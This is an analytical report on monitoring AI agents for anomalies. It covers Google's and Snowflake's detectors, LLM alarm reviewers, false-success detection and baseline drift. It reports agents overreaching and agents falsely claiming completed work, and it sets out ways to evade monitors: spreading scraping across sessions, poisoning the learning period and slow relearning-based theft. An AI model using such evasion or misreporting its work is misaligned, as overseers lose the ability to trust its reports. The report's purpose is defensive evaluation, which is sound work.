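Google's Agent Anomaly Detection was in private preview in September 2026. It covers agents built with Google's toolkit and run on Google's cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, these agents must record their traces in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does, and the traces must contain the text of prompts and responses. Google's customers therefore have to store prompts, which Salesforce leaves out to protect its customers' data. Agents without these records don't appear in the list of agents that a customer can choose to monitor.

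The analysis has three layers. First, statistical models and small machine-learning models scan all the traffic for outliers and filter out most ordinary sessions. A language model then reads the remaining sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. If a case needs a closer look, the third layer examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters. Google's overview doesn't explain how the first layer defines normal behaviour, for example whether it compares an agent with its own past.

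The system looks for misuse of tools (including prompt injection), abuse of privileges, failures that spread or loop endlessly, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of computing resources. It runs alongside an older Google service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that this older service watches for more conventional signs of intrusion, such as connections to known malicious addresses.

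### Copying a catalogue without breaking a rule

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls its list_inventory tool repeatedly, changing the offset (the number of items to skip), until it has fetched the whole catalogue. For a shop with 4,000 products, this would take 40 calls. Every call is permitted and none returns an error, so checking each call separately would reveal nothing wrong.

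The statistical pass flags the session because it contains many repetitive calls. The language model then reads the exchange and identifies it as systematic scraping. The finding is categorised as "resource exhaustion", with critical severity and a probability of 95%. It includes a rationale and recommended actions, such as limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool and requiring authorisation for bulk requests. Findings also list the detectors that fired and link to the recorded steps in the trace.

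The verdict could easily be wrong, because an employee doing a stocktake might also ask for 100 items at a time and go through the entire catalogue. To tell the employee from a competitor, the language model would need the user's identity and permissions, and the example includes neither.

The 95% is also hard to interpret. Google Cloud defines the score as the likelihood that a session contains a "true anomaly", but a stocktake can be a true anomaly and still be harmless. Even for anomalies, the figure is useful only if about 95 of every 100 findings with that score are correct, and Google reports no such check in its overview. Developers can have an application block further tool calls once a finding's severity and probability score exceed chosen thresholds. The analysis runs separately from the agent and doesn't slow it down, but the agent may have handed over the catalogue before the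 finding arrives.

Google plans to let customers describe their own anomalies in plain language and test the descriptions on past traffic. For example, a shop could check how often a rule against bulk listing would have interrupted a stocktake.

### Overreach, misuse and authorisation

Snowflake described its system, Dangerous Agent Activity Detection, in October 2026. It looks for two kinds of harm. In agent overreach, the agent goes beyond a legitimate request, for example by trying to break into another system while investigating an outage. In user-directed misuse, the user intends the harm, for example when an employee uses an agent to bypass an approval and send sensitive files out of the company.

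Comparing an agent's actions with the user's request, as Claude Code's auto mode does, can reveal overreach. To catch misuse, the reviewer also has to compare the request with what the user is authorised to do.

Snowflake therefore gives its reviewing model context as well as the trace, such as the user's role and the scope of work the company has authorised. Software first removes access keys and user identities from the traces. A lightweight model then discards the traces that look benign, and the more capable reviewing model reads the rest. Both models return a decision, the supporting evidence, a short rationale and a confidence score. Snowflake also wants to add automated safety signals from OpenAI to the context.

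Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt*, another account of the detector, describes a narrower scope. The detector is meant to catch cyber misuse by users, not agent misbehaviour in general, although some of the confirmed cases involved agents that had done more than they were asked to.

### Snowflake's internal trials

In a three-week trial, Snowflake ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions from employees whose job is to attack the company's own systems. The detector found potentially risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts once it took their authorised scope into account. Snowflake gives no closer comparison of the detector's results with and without context.

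The result shows that context can remove false alarms, but not that the detector still catches attacks. Snowflake reports no session in which a tester exceeded the authorised scope, so a rule that ignored everything the testers did would have performed just as well. Such a rule would also miss an intruder who had taken over a tester's account. Including a few out-of-scope attacks among the authorised ones would have made the trial more informative.

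A second trial used about 12,000 traces from engineering staff, and the detector flagged three people. In one case, an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace, which Snowflake confirmed as misbehaviour. The other two people were doing software development that resembled network enumeration, the listing of machines and services that intruders often do early in an attack. A precision of one in three is respectable, but with only three cases the true value could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Snowflake doesn't give the number of engineers, so the false-positive rate per person is unknown.

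Snowflake also had three reasoning models review every trace, including those the detector had cleared, and sent disagreements to human reviewers. This is a sensible way to look for missed cases, though it would overlook any that all three models misjudged in the same way. Snowflake hasn't published how many missed cases it found.

The most informative numbers come from *Beyond the Prompt*, which reports a review of 610 flagged sessions:

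| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how the 28 open cases turned out. Most false alarms were routine tasks such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. The 610 sessions may not all have passed through both models, so the final alerts may be more precise. But Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for context, which is a reason to be careful with scores like Google's 95%.

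Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 of its own traces a day and reports a flag rate below 0.2%, or at most about 36 flags a day. If 3.4% of those flags were correct, the company would find up to about one real case a day. If one in three were correct, as in the engineering trial, it would find up to 12. Snowflake promises future customers "clear findings backed by evidence instead of alert noise", but the flag rate doesn't show how many flags are correct.

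### Language models as alarm reviewers

In both systems, a language model decides which of the suspicious cases are harmless. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests five models on a similar job. Its benchmark, AuditBench, consists of operating-system logs, which record events such as a program opening a file or connecting to another machine. The researchers created some of the scenarios on virtual machines in their lab and took others from OpTC, a public dataset from DARPA, the American defence research agency. Three of the seven authors work at Google, so the study isn't entirely independent of the companies selling such reviewers.

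In the alarm-review task, a model reads a log and decides whether it shows an attack. Most logs were too long to read at once, so the researchers split them into excerpts of 400 lines. A model found an attack if it flagged any excerpt from it, and each harmless excerpt it flagged counted as a false positive. With the logs in a condensed format and the improved version of the prompt, the results were:

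| Model | Laboratory: attacks found | Laboratory: harmless excerpts flagged | OpTC: attacks found | OpTC: harmless excerpts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 5 | 0% | 5 of 5 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 5 of 5 | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 0% | 5 of 5 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 86% | 5 of 5 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 86% | 5 of 5 | 80% |

The perfect detection rates of the two Gemini models are very weak evidence that they can recognise attacks. The OpTC attacks had between three and seven excerpts each, so a program that flagged 80% of excerpts at random would have found all five attacks about 99% of the time.

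The harmless OpTC logs averaged 14.5 excerpts each. At an 8% false-alarm rate per excerpt, a log of that length would have about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent.

Five of the ten harmless OpTC scenarios were false alarms from an existing attack detector, so they closely resemble what a low-compute first check would send to the second stage. The other five came from randomly chosen periods, and the main results combine both groups.

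These percentages don't apply to Google or Snowflake. An operating-system log doesn't contain the user's request, which might be enough to show that a stocktake is harmless. The sample was also small, with only 21 harmless excerpts from the laboratory. The models tested date from 2025, and Google and Snowflake don't name the models they use.

The differences between models are more relevant, with false-positive rates ranging from 0% to 86% on the same excerpts with the same prompt. Changing the prompt helped some models and hurt others. A customer therefore learns very little from knowing that a language model reviews the alarms, unless the supplier has measured that model with that prompt. Anand and colleagues also concluded from the models' explanations that the models were overly sensitive to unusual names and high-volume activity. If the same is true of Google's reviewer, a statistical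 pass that selects sessions for their volume will send it the harmless sessions it is most likely to misjudge.

### Agents that report false success

A reviewer can also be too trusting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, in which an agent reports that it has done something, such as issuing a refund, when the database shows that it hasn't. The main data were 9,876 traces from τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark used in the study of prompt-injection detectors. The benchmark automatically checks the final state of the database. Of the traces, 1,730 failed, and 616 of the failures were false successes.

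Advani had five language models judge a sample of about 300 traces, using five different prompts. Advani measured how well the judges separated false successes from real ones by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the summary score that Jacob and colleagues criticised. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random false success gets a higher suspicion score than a random real success. If a judge gives two false successes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three real ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the false success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5.

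No judge exceeded 0.65, even when given the benchmark's full task specification, which the agents never had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest, scoring 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the trace.

A simple word-frequency classifier scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It counts words and word pairs in the agent's closing message, gives less weight to those common across messages, and learns from labelled examples which ones accompany false success. The labels were also based partly on the closing message's wording, so the classifier could have just learned the labelling rule. Advani checked this by training a version on everything except the closing message, and it did almost as well.

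The judges failed because they treated confident language as evidence that the agent had finished the task. On AppWorld, a second benchmark, the agents wrote no closing message, and the judges treated long sequences of actions as a sign of success. Their best AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.95 for a classifier trained on the sequence of actions. The task on AppWorld was to distinguish false successes from failures that the agent had admitted, which differs from the task on τ²-bench.

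When each method flagged 10% of the τ²-bench traces, the classifier found 72% of the false successes with a precision of 50%. The best judge found 13% with a precision of 58%. The judge's precision looks higher only because about 45% of the traces in its test set were false successes, according to the published figures, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. With the classifier's share of false successes, the judge's precision would have been about 11%.

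This result is not enough reason for Google and Snowflake to replace their language models with word counts. Advani trained the classifier on hundreds of labelled examples, while the judges had none. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67, barely better than the best judge's. It needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field to recover most of the loss. Snowflake's review produced only 21 confirmed cases, and attackers vary their methods more than agents vary their closing messages.

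The task is also different. To detect a false success, a judge has to notice that something is missing from the trace, such as a call that issues the refund, whereas the 40 calls that copy a catalogue appear in the trace.

The judges' bias towards confident language is more likely to carry over, because an agent that has deleted the wrong files may also end with a confident summary of its work. Google's system evaluates the agent's reasoning as well as its tool calls, while Anthropic hides the agent's text from auto mode's classifier. Advani's results weakly support Anthropic's choice. Removing the closing message improved the scores of four of the five judges, but by less than 0.08, which could be chance in a sample of this size.

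### Sessions the language model never reads

As in Anthropic's cascades, a better second stage can't recover what the first has discarded. In Google's example, the copying stood out because the agent made 40 calls in one session. A thief could instead request 200 products a day, with two calls per session, and copy the whole catalogue in 20 days. If ordinary customers also make about two calls per session, none of these sessions would be an outlier.

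A language model that read the trace would probably recognise the fraudulent £60 refund as out of place, but a statistical pass has little reason to select a session with one ordinary-looking payment.

Snowflake's screening model reads the traces themselves, so it has a better chance of selecting the refund. However, Snowflake splits long sessions into overlapping parts, which can separate a request from a harmful action many steps later, although the system combines the findings for each session afterwards. The system also rejects an entire session if a final scan finds sensitive data that the redaction missed. It records this as a failure, not a benign result, but someone still has to follow it up. Sessions in which an agent handles passwords or keys are probably the most likely to fail the scan, and they are also among the most valuable to a thief.

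Loosening the first-stage check would send more traces to the language model, but it would also produce more false alarms. If Snowflake's reasoning model wrongly flagged 8% of harmless traces, the lowest rate in the OpTC results, it could review at most about 450 of them a day without exceeding 36 flags. The screening model would therefore have to discard at least 97% of the day's traffic.

A company can estimate how many harmful traces it discards by having people read a random sample of the discarded traces. The sample has to be large, because even if reviewers found nothing harmful in 1,000 discarded traces, the true share of harmful ones could still be as high as 0.3%. At Snowflake's volume, that would be more than 50 missed traces a day, compared with at most 36 flagged ones.

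## Keeping a baseline current: AWS guidance and the AEBA draft

Salesforce's scores and TraceAegis both compare an agent with its past behaviour, so they become less accurate when a company gives the agent a new model, new tools or new work. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes advice on building baselines and keeping them up to date. The internet-draft Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA) proposes a way to tell harmless changes from attacks. Neither source includes an error rate, so the calculations below use an invented agent.

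### What AWS tells customers to measure

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends choosing different measures for each kind of agent, because a threshold that suits one will either miss attacks on another or raise false alarms. The measures in this table are AWS's examples, and the explanations are illustrations:

| Agent | What to measure | A rise could mean an attack | Or ordinary work |
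|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Emails sent out, records read across different customers | An injected instruction is leaking customer data | A product recall |
| Coding | Commits (saved changes to code), commands run | A hijacked agent is planting code | A large clean-up of old code |
| Data analysis | Queries, joins between tables | A thief is assembling a copy of the database | The annual report |

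CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, learns a band of normal values for each measure and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it. The band adapts to regular variation, which AWS says produces fewer false positives than a fixed threshold.

In *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, AWS advises recording an agent for two to four weeks before relying on its baseline. Salesforce allows 14 days. AWS recommends recording, among other things, how many reasoning steps the agent takes, which tools it picks, how often it hands a case to a person and how many tasks it completes. After this period, AWS recommends updating the baseline weekly for an agent whose developers are still changing it, and monthly or less often for a stable one.

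AWS recommends that software investigate performance anomalies, people review behavioural ones, and security anomalies go straight to an urgent queue. Sorting them is hard because the same activity can fit more than one category. An agent that suddenly reads thousands of customer records could be a behavioural or a security anomaly, depending on why it is reading them.

For severe anomalies, AWS recommends automatic containment. Software saves a copy of the agent's memory and open sessions for investigators, withdraws its permissions and alerts the systems that depend on it. AWS also suggests requiring more than one person to approve putting the agent back into service. Containment limits the damage from a real attack, but a false alarm that triggers it does much more harm than one that only adds an entry to an analyst's queue.

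### Agents without a usable history

A new agent has no past behaviour to compare with, so for its first two to four weeks a company has to rely on other controls, such as fixed limits and checking each action against the user's request. Some agents never run long enough to build up a history. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports an example from a software company's security chief, in which AI activity on a virtual machine lasted 30 seconds. A security team might see the network traffic and still not know which agent produced it. The only practical baseline for such agents is one for the type of job, built from many short-lived agents that did the same work.

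Misuse during the learning period is a different problem, because the detector learns it as normal. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the company sets the alarm three standard deviations above the average, at 35. But a thief uses the agent for five hours during the two-week learning period, making 200 calls in each. The average rises only to about 23, but the standard deviation rises to about 22, which puts the alarm at about 90. The thief could later add 50 calls to every hour with almost no risk of detection.

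Short bursts like this affect percentiles less. The number of calls that 95% of hours stay below would rise only from about 28 to 29. But if the misuse occurred in every hour of the learning period, no statistic based on that agent alone would reveal it. The company would need to compare the agent with similar ones, or have someone review its activity in those weeks.

Rarely used agents are hard to baseline for the opposite reason. An agent that prepares a quarterly tax return on one day has about a 15% chance of running during a two-week learning period that starts at random. If the baseline covered only the past month, every run would look new. Some human users are hard to baseline for the same reason. Help Net Security quotes a healthcare security leader whose authorised users may log in several times in three months and then stay away for up to a year. A rule that treats every login after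 a long absence as suspicious would flag these users' legitimate logins.

### One upgrade, 27 alarms a week

Drift is a change in an agent's normal behaviour over time. Suppose the company upgrades the model behind the agent that makes 20 calls an hour. The new model checks its work more often and makes 30 calls an hour, still with a standard deviation of 5. If the hourly counts follow a normal distribution, the old alarm at 35 was (35 − 20) / 5 = 3 standard deviations above the average, and it is now only (35 − 30) / 5 = 1 above it:

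| | Average calls an hour | Alarm set at | Hours with an alarm | Alarms a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 20 | 35 | 0.13% | 0.2 |
| After the upgrade | 30 | 35 | 16% | 27 |
| After relearning | 30 | 45 | 0.13% | 0.2 |

The agent has done nothing wrong, but its alarms have become over 100 times as frequent. If hours are independent, about 98% of days now contain at least one alarm. AWS warns of this problem when it says that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. If the alarm also triggered automatic containment, the company would lose the agent about six hours after the upgrade, on average.

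Relearning the baseline solves this quickly. If the baseline covers the past four weeks, one week of new data raises the alarm threshold to about 42, and the share of hours with an alarm falls to 0.7%. The threshold then rises too far for a while, because a window that mixes old and new behaviour has a larger standard deviation than either. It reaches about 47 after three weeks and settles at 45 only when the last of the old data has dropped out. CloudWatch's learned bands are more elaborate than this three-standard-deviation rule, so its figures would differ.

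### The same relearning hides a slow theft

Now suppose there is no upgrade, but an attacker controls the agent and adds one call an hour in the first week, two in the second, and so on. The company relearns the baseline every week from the previous week's calls, so the alarm threshold is always 15 calls above last week's average but only 14 above this week's. An alarm goes off in 0.26% of hours, or about once every two weeks instead of once a month, and few analysts would notice that change.

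After ten weeks, the agent averages 30 calls an hour and the attacker has made 9,240 extra calls, which would yield 9,240 customer records if each call read a different one. By then, an alarm fixed at 35 calls an hour would go off in 16% of hours, as it did after the upgrade. Axelsson warned in 2000 that attackers could train a detector to accept their activity as normal, and automatic relearning makes this easier because nobody has to approve the new baseline.

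Call counts alone can't separate the two cases, since both end at 30 calls an hour. The upgrade causes a sudden jump and the theft a gradual rise, but this difference is unreliable because a growing business also causes a gradual rise and an impatient thief causes a jump. AWS therefore recommends displaying anomalies alongside deployment events, so that an analyst can see whether a jump followed an upgrade. It also distinguishes between changes in an agent's inputs, changes in the right response to those inputs, and a decline in the quality of the agent's work. For example, a new product may bring different questions, while a new refund policy may require different answers to the same questions. Relearning the baseline makes sense in both cases, but it would hide a decline in quality.

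### Signed records of change

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) goes further and uses deployment records to detect unusual behaviour. It proposes a common format for records of what agents do, so that monitoring products from different companies can exchange them. The format includes "deployment events" for new code, updated dependencies (outside software that the agent relies on) and changes of model version. If an agent's behaviour shifts abruptly with no deployment event beforehand, the system raises a deviation signal.

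Every record has a cryptographic signature that shows which key signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. It also has a sequence number and a digital fingerprint of the agent's previous record, so deleting a record leaves a detectable gap. An attacker who replaced the agent's model would need a valid signing key to make the replacement look like an official upgrade.

However, a signature doesn't show that an upgrade is safe. If a company unknowingly installs a dependency containing malicious code, it will still sign a genuine deployment event. If a supplier changes a hosted model without telling its customers, they will have no event to sign, and even a harmless change will raise an alarm. Sharif describes AEBA as a complement to software checks before deployment and acknowledges that it can't detect a malicious agent whose behaviour always stays within its baseline.

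To catch gradual attacks, AEBA requires two baselines, with recommended windows of 24 hours and 90 days, and treats a large gap between them as a warning. This would probably work against the ten-week theft. By the tenth week, the past day's average would be almost 6 calls an hour above the 90-day average, while chance typically moves a daily average by only about 1. But the longer window mainly forces a thief to go slower, because adding one call an hour each month instead of each week would keep the gap between 1 and 2, which is much harder to distinguish from chance.

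The 90-day baseline also reacts slowly to legitimate upgrades. Forty-five days after the agent's average rises from 20 to 30, the 90-day average is still only 25. A deployment event can explain the original jump, but Sharif doesn't specify how a detector should treat the gap that remains for weeks afterwards. The 90-day window is also slightly too short for many quarterly jobs, because most quarters last 91 or 92 days.

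AEBA also compares an agent with a peer group of agents that have the same purpose or role. If a company upgrades 50 delivery agents and all of them start making 30 calls an hour, the upgrade is the likely cause, but if only one does, it should be investigated. An authority that both sides recognise has to sign each group's membership list, so that an agent can't falsely claim to belong to a group with looser norms. Peer groups can also provide a provisional baseline for a new agent. They can't expose an attack that reaches all 50 agents through a shared dependency.

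Sharif also proposes that an agent carry its baseline when it moves to another company's systems. This would shorten the learning period, but the old baseline may not fit the new site, just as the baselines for one printing program differed between MIT and the University of New Mexico.

### A score from 0 to 1

For each recorded event, AEBA calculates a deviation score from the rate of events, the mix of event types, the choice of tool and the agreement with the peer group, weighted as each supplier chooses. A score of 0 means behaviour identical to the baseline, and 1 means the largest deviation seen during the baseline period. Larger deviations presumably also score 1, so an hour slightly busier than the record could score the same as a massive theft. Misuse during the baseline period would raise the maximum and so lower the scores of later attacks.

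The draft works through one example, a shopping agent that makes 95% of its payments through the payment service Stripe, usually pays around $40 at a time and produces eight events a minute. An injected prompt makes it try repeatedly, for 30 seconds, to send $5,000 to a new recipient through a different service. The service, the recipient, the rate of 15 events in half a minute and the lack of any activity other than payments all raise the score, and the system recommends suspending the agent. By then it may have attempted payments worth $75,000. A $4,000 limit on single payments would have blocked them all without any baseline. The example shows how the parts of the score fit together, but it doesn't test the system on gradual or ordinary-looking attacks, for which deployment records and peer groups would matter more.

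AEBA is an independent submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, but it is not itself a standard. Its only named contributor, Sharif, works for a company called CyberSecAI. Sharif published the first version in April 2026 and a nearly identical revision in August, and the revision expires in February 2027. It reports no implementation or test, and it still omits the exact format of a baseline record, which two companies would need to exchange one reliably.

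### NIST's examples for monitoring agents

Official guidance is at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and received more than 1,400 comments, including many requests for more on agents.

NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) offered examples for a working session in May. Under "behavioral observability", it suggests watching for unexpected increases in an agent's privileges, unusual sequences of actions and activity outside normal operating patterns. Other examples include excessive tool calls, suspicious prompts and signs of data theft. NIST also suggests keeping logs that connect each action to the user's request and any approvals. An analyst could use these logs to check whether an unusual action was part of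 the task, which Salesforce's alerts don't show.

These were topics for discussion, not adopted guidance. NIST preferred to put advice on agents in selected parts of the profile rather than in a separate section. The examples don't specify a learning period, a rule for updating a baseline or an acceptable rate of false alarms, so a company that followed them would have to set these itself.

### Are agents more predictable than people?

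Many agents do one narrow job with a few tools, and they don't go on holiday or change departments. Sharif estimates that agents also generate between ten and a thousand times as many events as human users. For the agent that makes 20 calls an hour, two weeks provide 336 hourly counts, enough to estimate the hourly average to within about half a call if the hours are independent. A person who logs in once each working day provides ten logins in the same period. According to MSSP Alert, the security company Exabeam says it applies methods it refined on people over a decade "directly to AI agents".

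TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion article by a security executive at the same company, emphasises the differences between people and agents. It describes people as mostly working predictable hours with a consistent set of applications. Agents can legitimately work at 3 am and contact dozens of services within seconds, so unusual hours and bursts of activity are much less useful as warning signs for agents than for people. Agents also choose their own steps, and a company may later give them more permissions. The two accounts from Exabeam are compatible if the method stays the same and each agent has its own baseline, but the article gives no data on how well this works.

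High volume has benefits, but it also produces more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of events, a person with 100 events a day causes one false alarm every ten days, while an agent with 10,000 events a day causes ten a day. The agent's detector needs an error rate 100 times lower to produce the same workload.

How easy it is to baseline behaviour probably depends more on the kind of task than on whether a person or an agent does it. The hospital agent in the TraceAegis tests should be easier to baseline than most employees, while a coding agent may be harder. Datadog's results with well-defined and vague tasks are consistent with this.

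### What security teams say about their own baselines

Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring for people and agents, published a survey on the subject in November 2026. IT Brew reports that the survey covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The answers are opinions and don't measure how well any baseline detects attacks.

About half of the respondents said their organisations maintained baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. When asked how well they could establish normal behaviour for agents, 46% answered "not at all effective", about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, and few were in between. This split may be because many in the lowest group had no baseline for agents at all, in which case the 46% reflects missing baselines more than ineffective ones. Geller (2026), in *Companies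 struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, describes the same group as unable to establish safe baselines, which is a stronger claim than a low self-rating.

Respondents were more confident about behavioural baselining in general, which 87% described as mostly or comprehensively in operation in their organisations, according to IT Brew. A company with good baselines for employees could give that answer and have none for agents. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many companies lack a full list of their agents and that current tools tend to focus on human behaviour. She recommends giving each agent an owner who defines what is normal for it. The owner would also be a good person to ask whether a sudden jump in activity came from an upgrade.

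About 72% considered their organisations better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. This doesn't settle the dispute over predictability, because non-human identities include accounts that run a backup at the same time every night. A company could monitor those accounts very well and still not know what its coding agents normally do.

Respondents most often cited false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to using baselines more widely. Just over half said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly. At four hours each, the 27 weekly alarms from the upgraded agent would take 108 hours, nearly the full working time of three people. In practice, an analyst who knew about the upgrade would dismiss most of them in minutes, and might also dismiss an alarm caused by a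 real attack.
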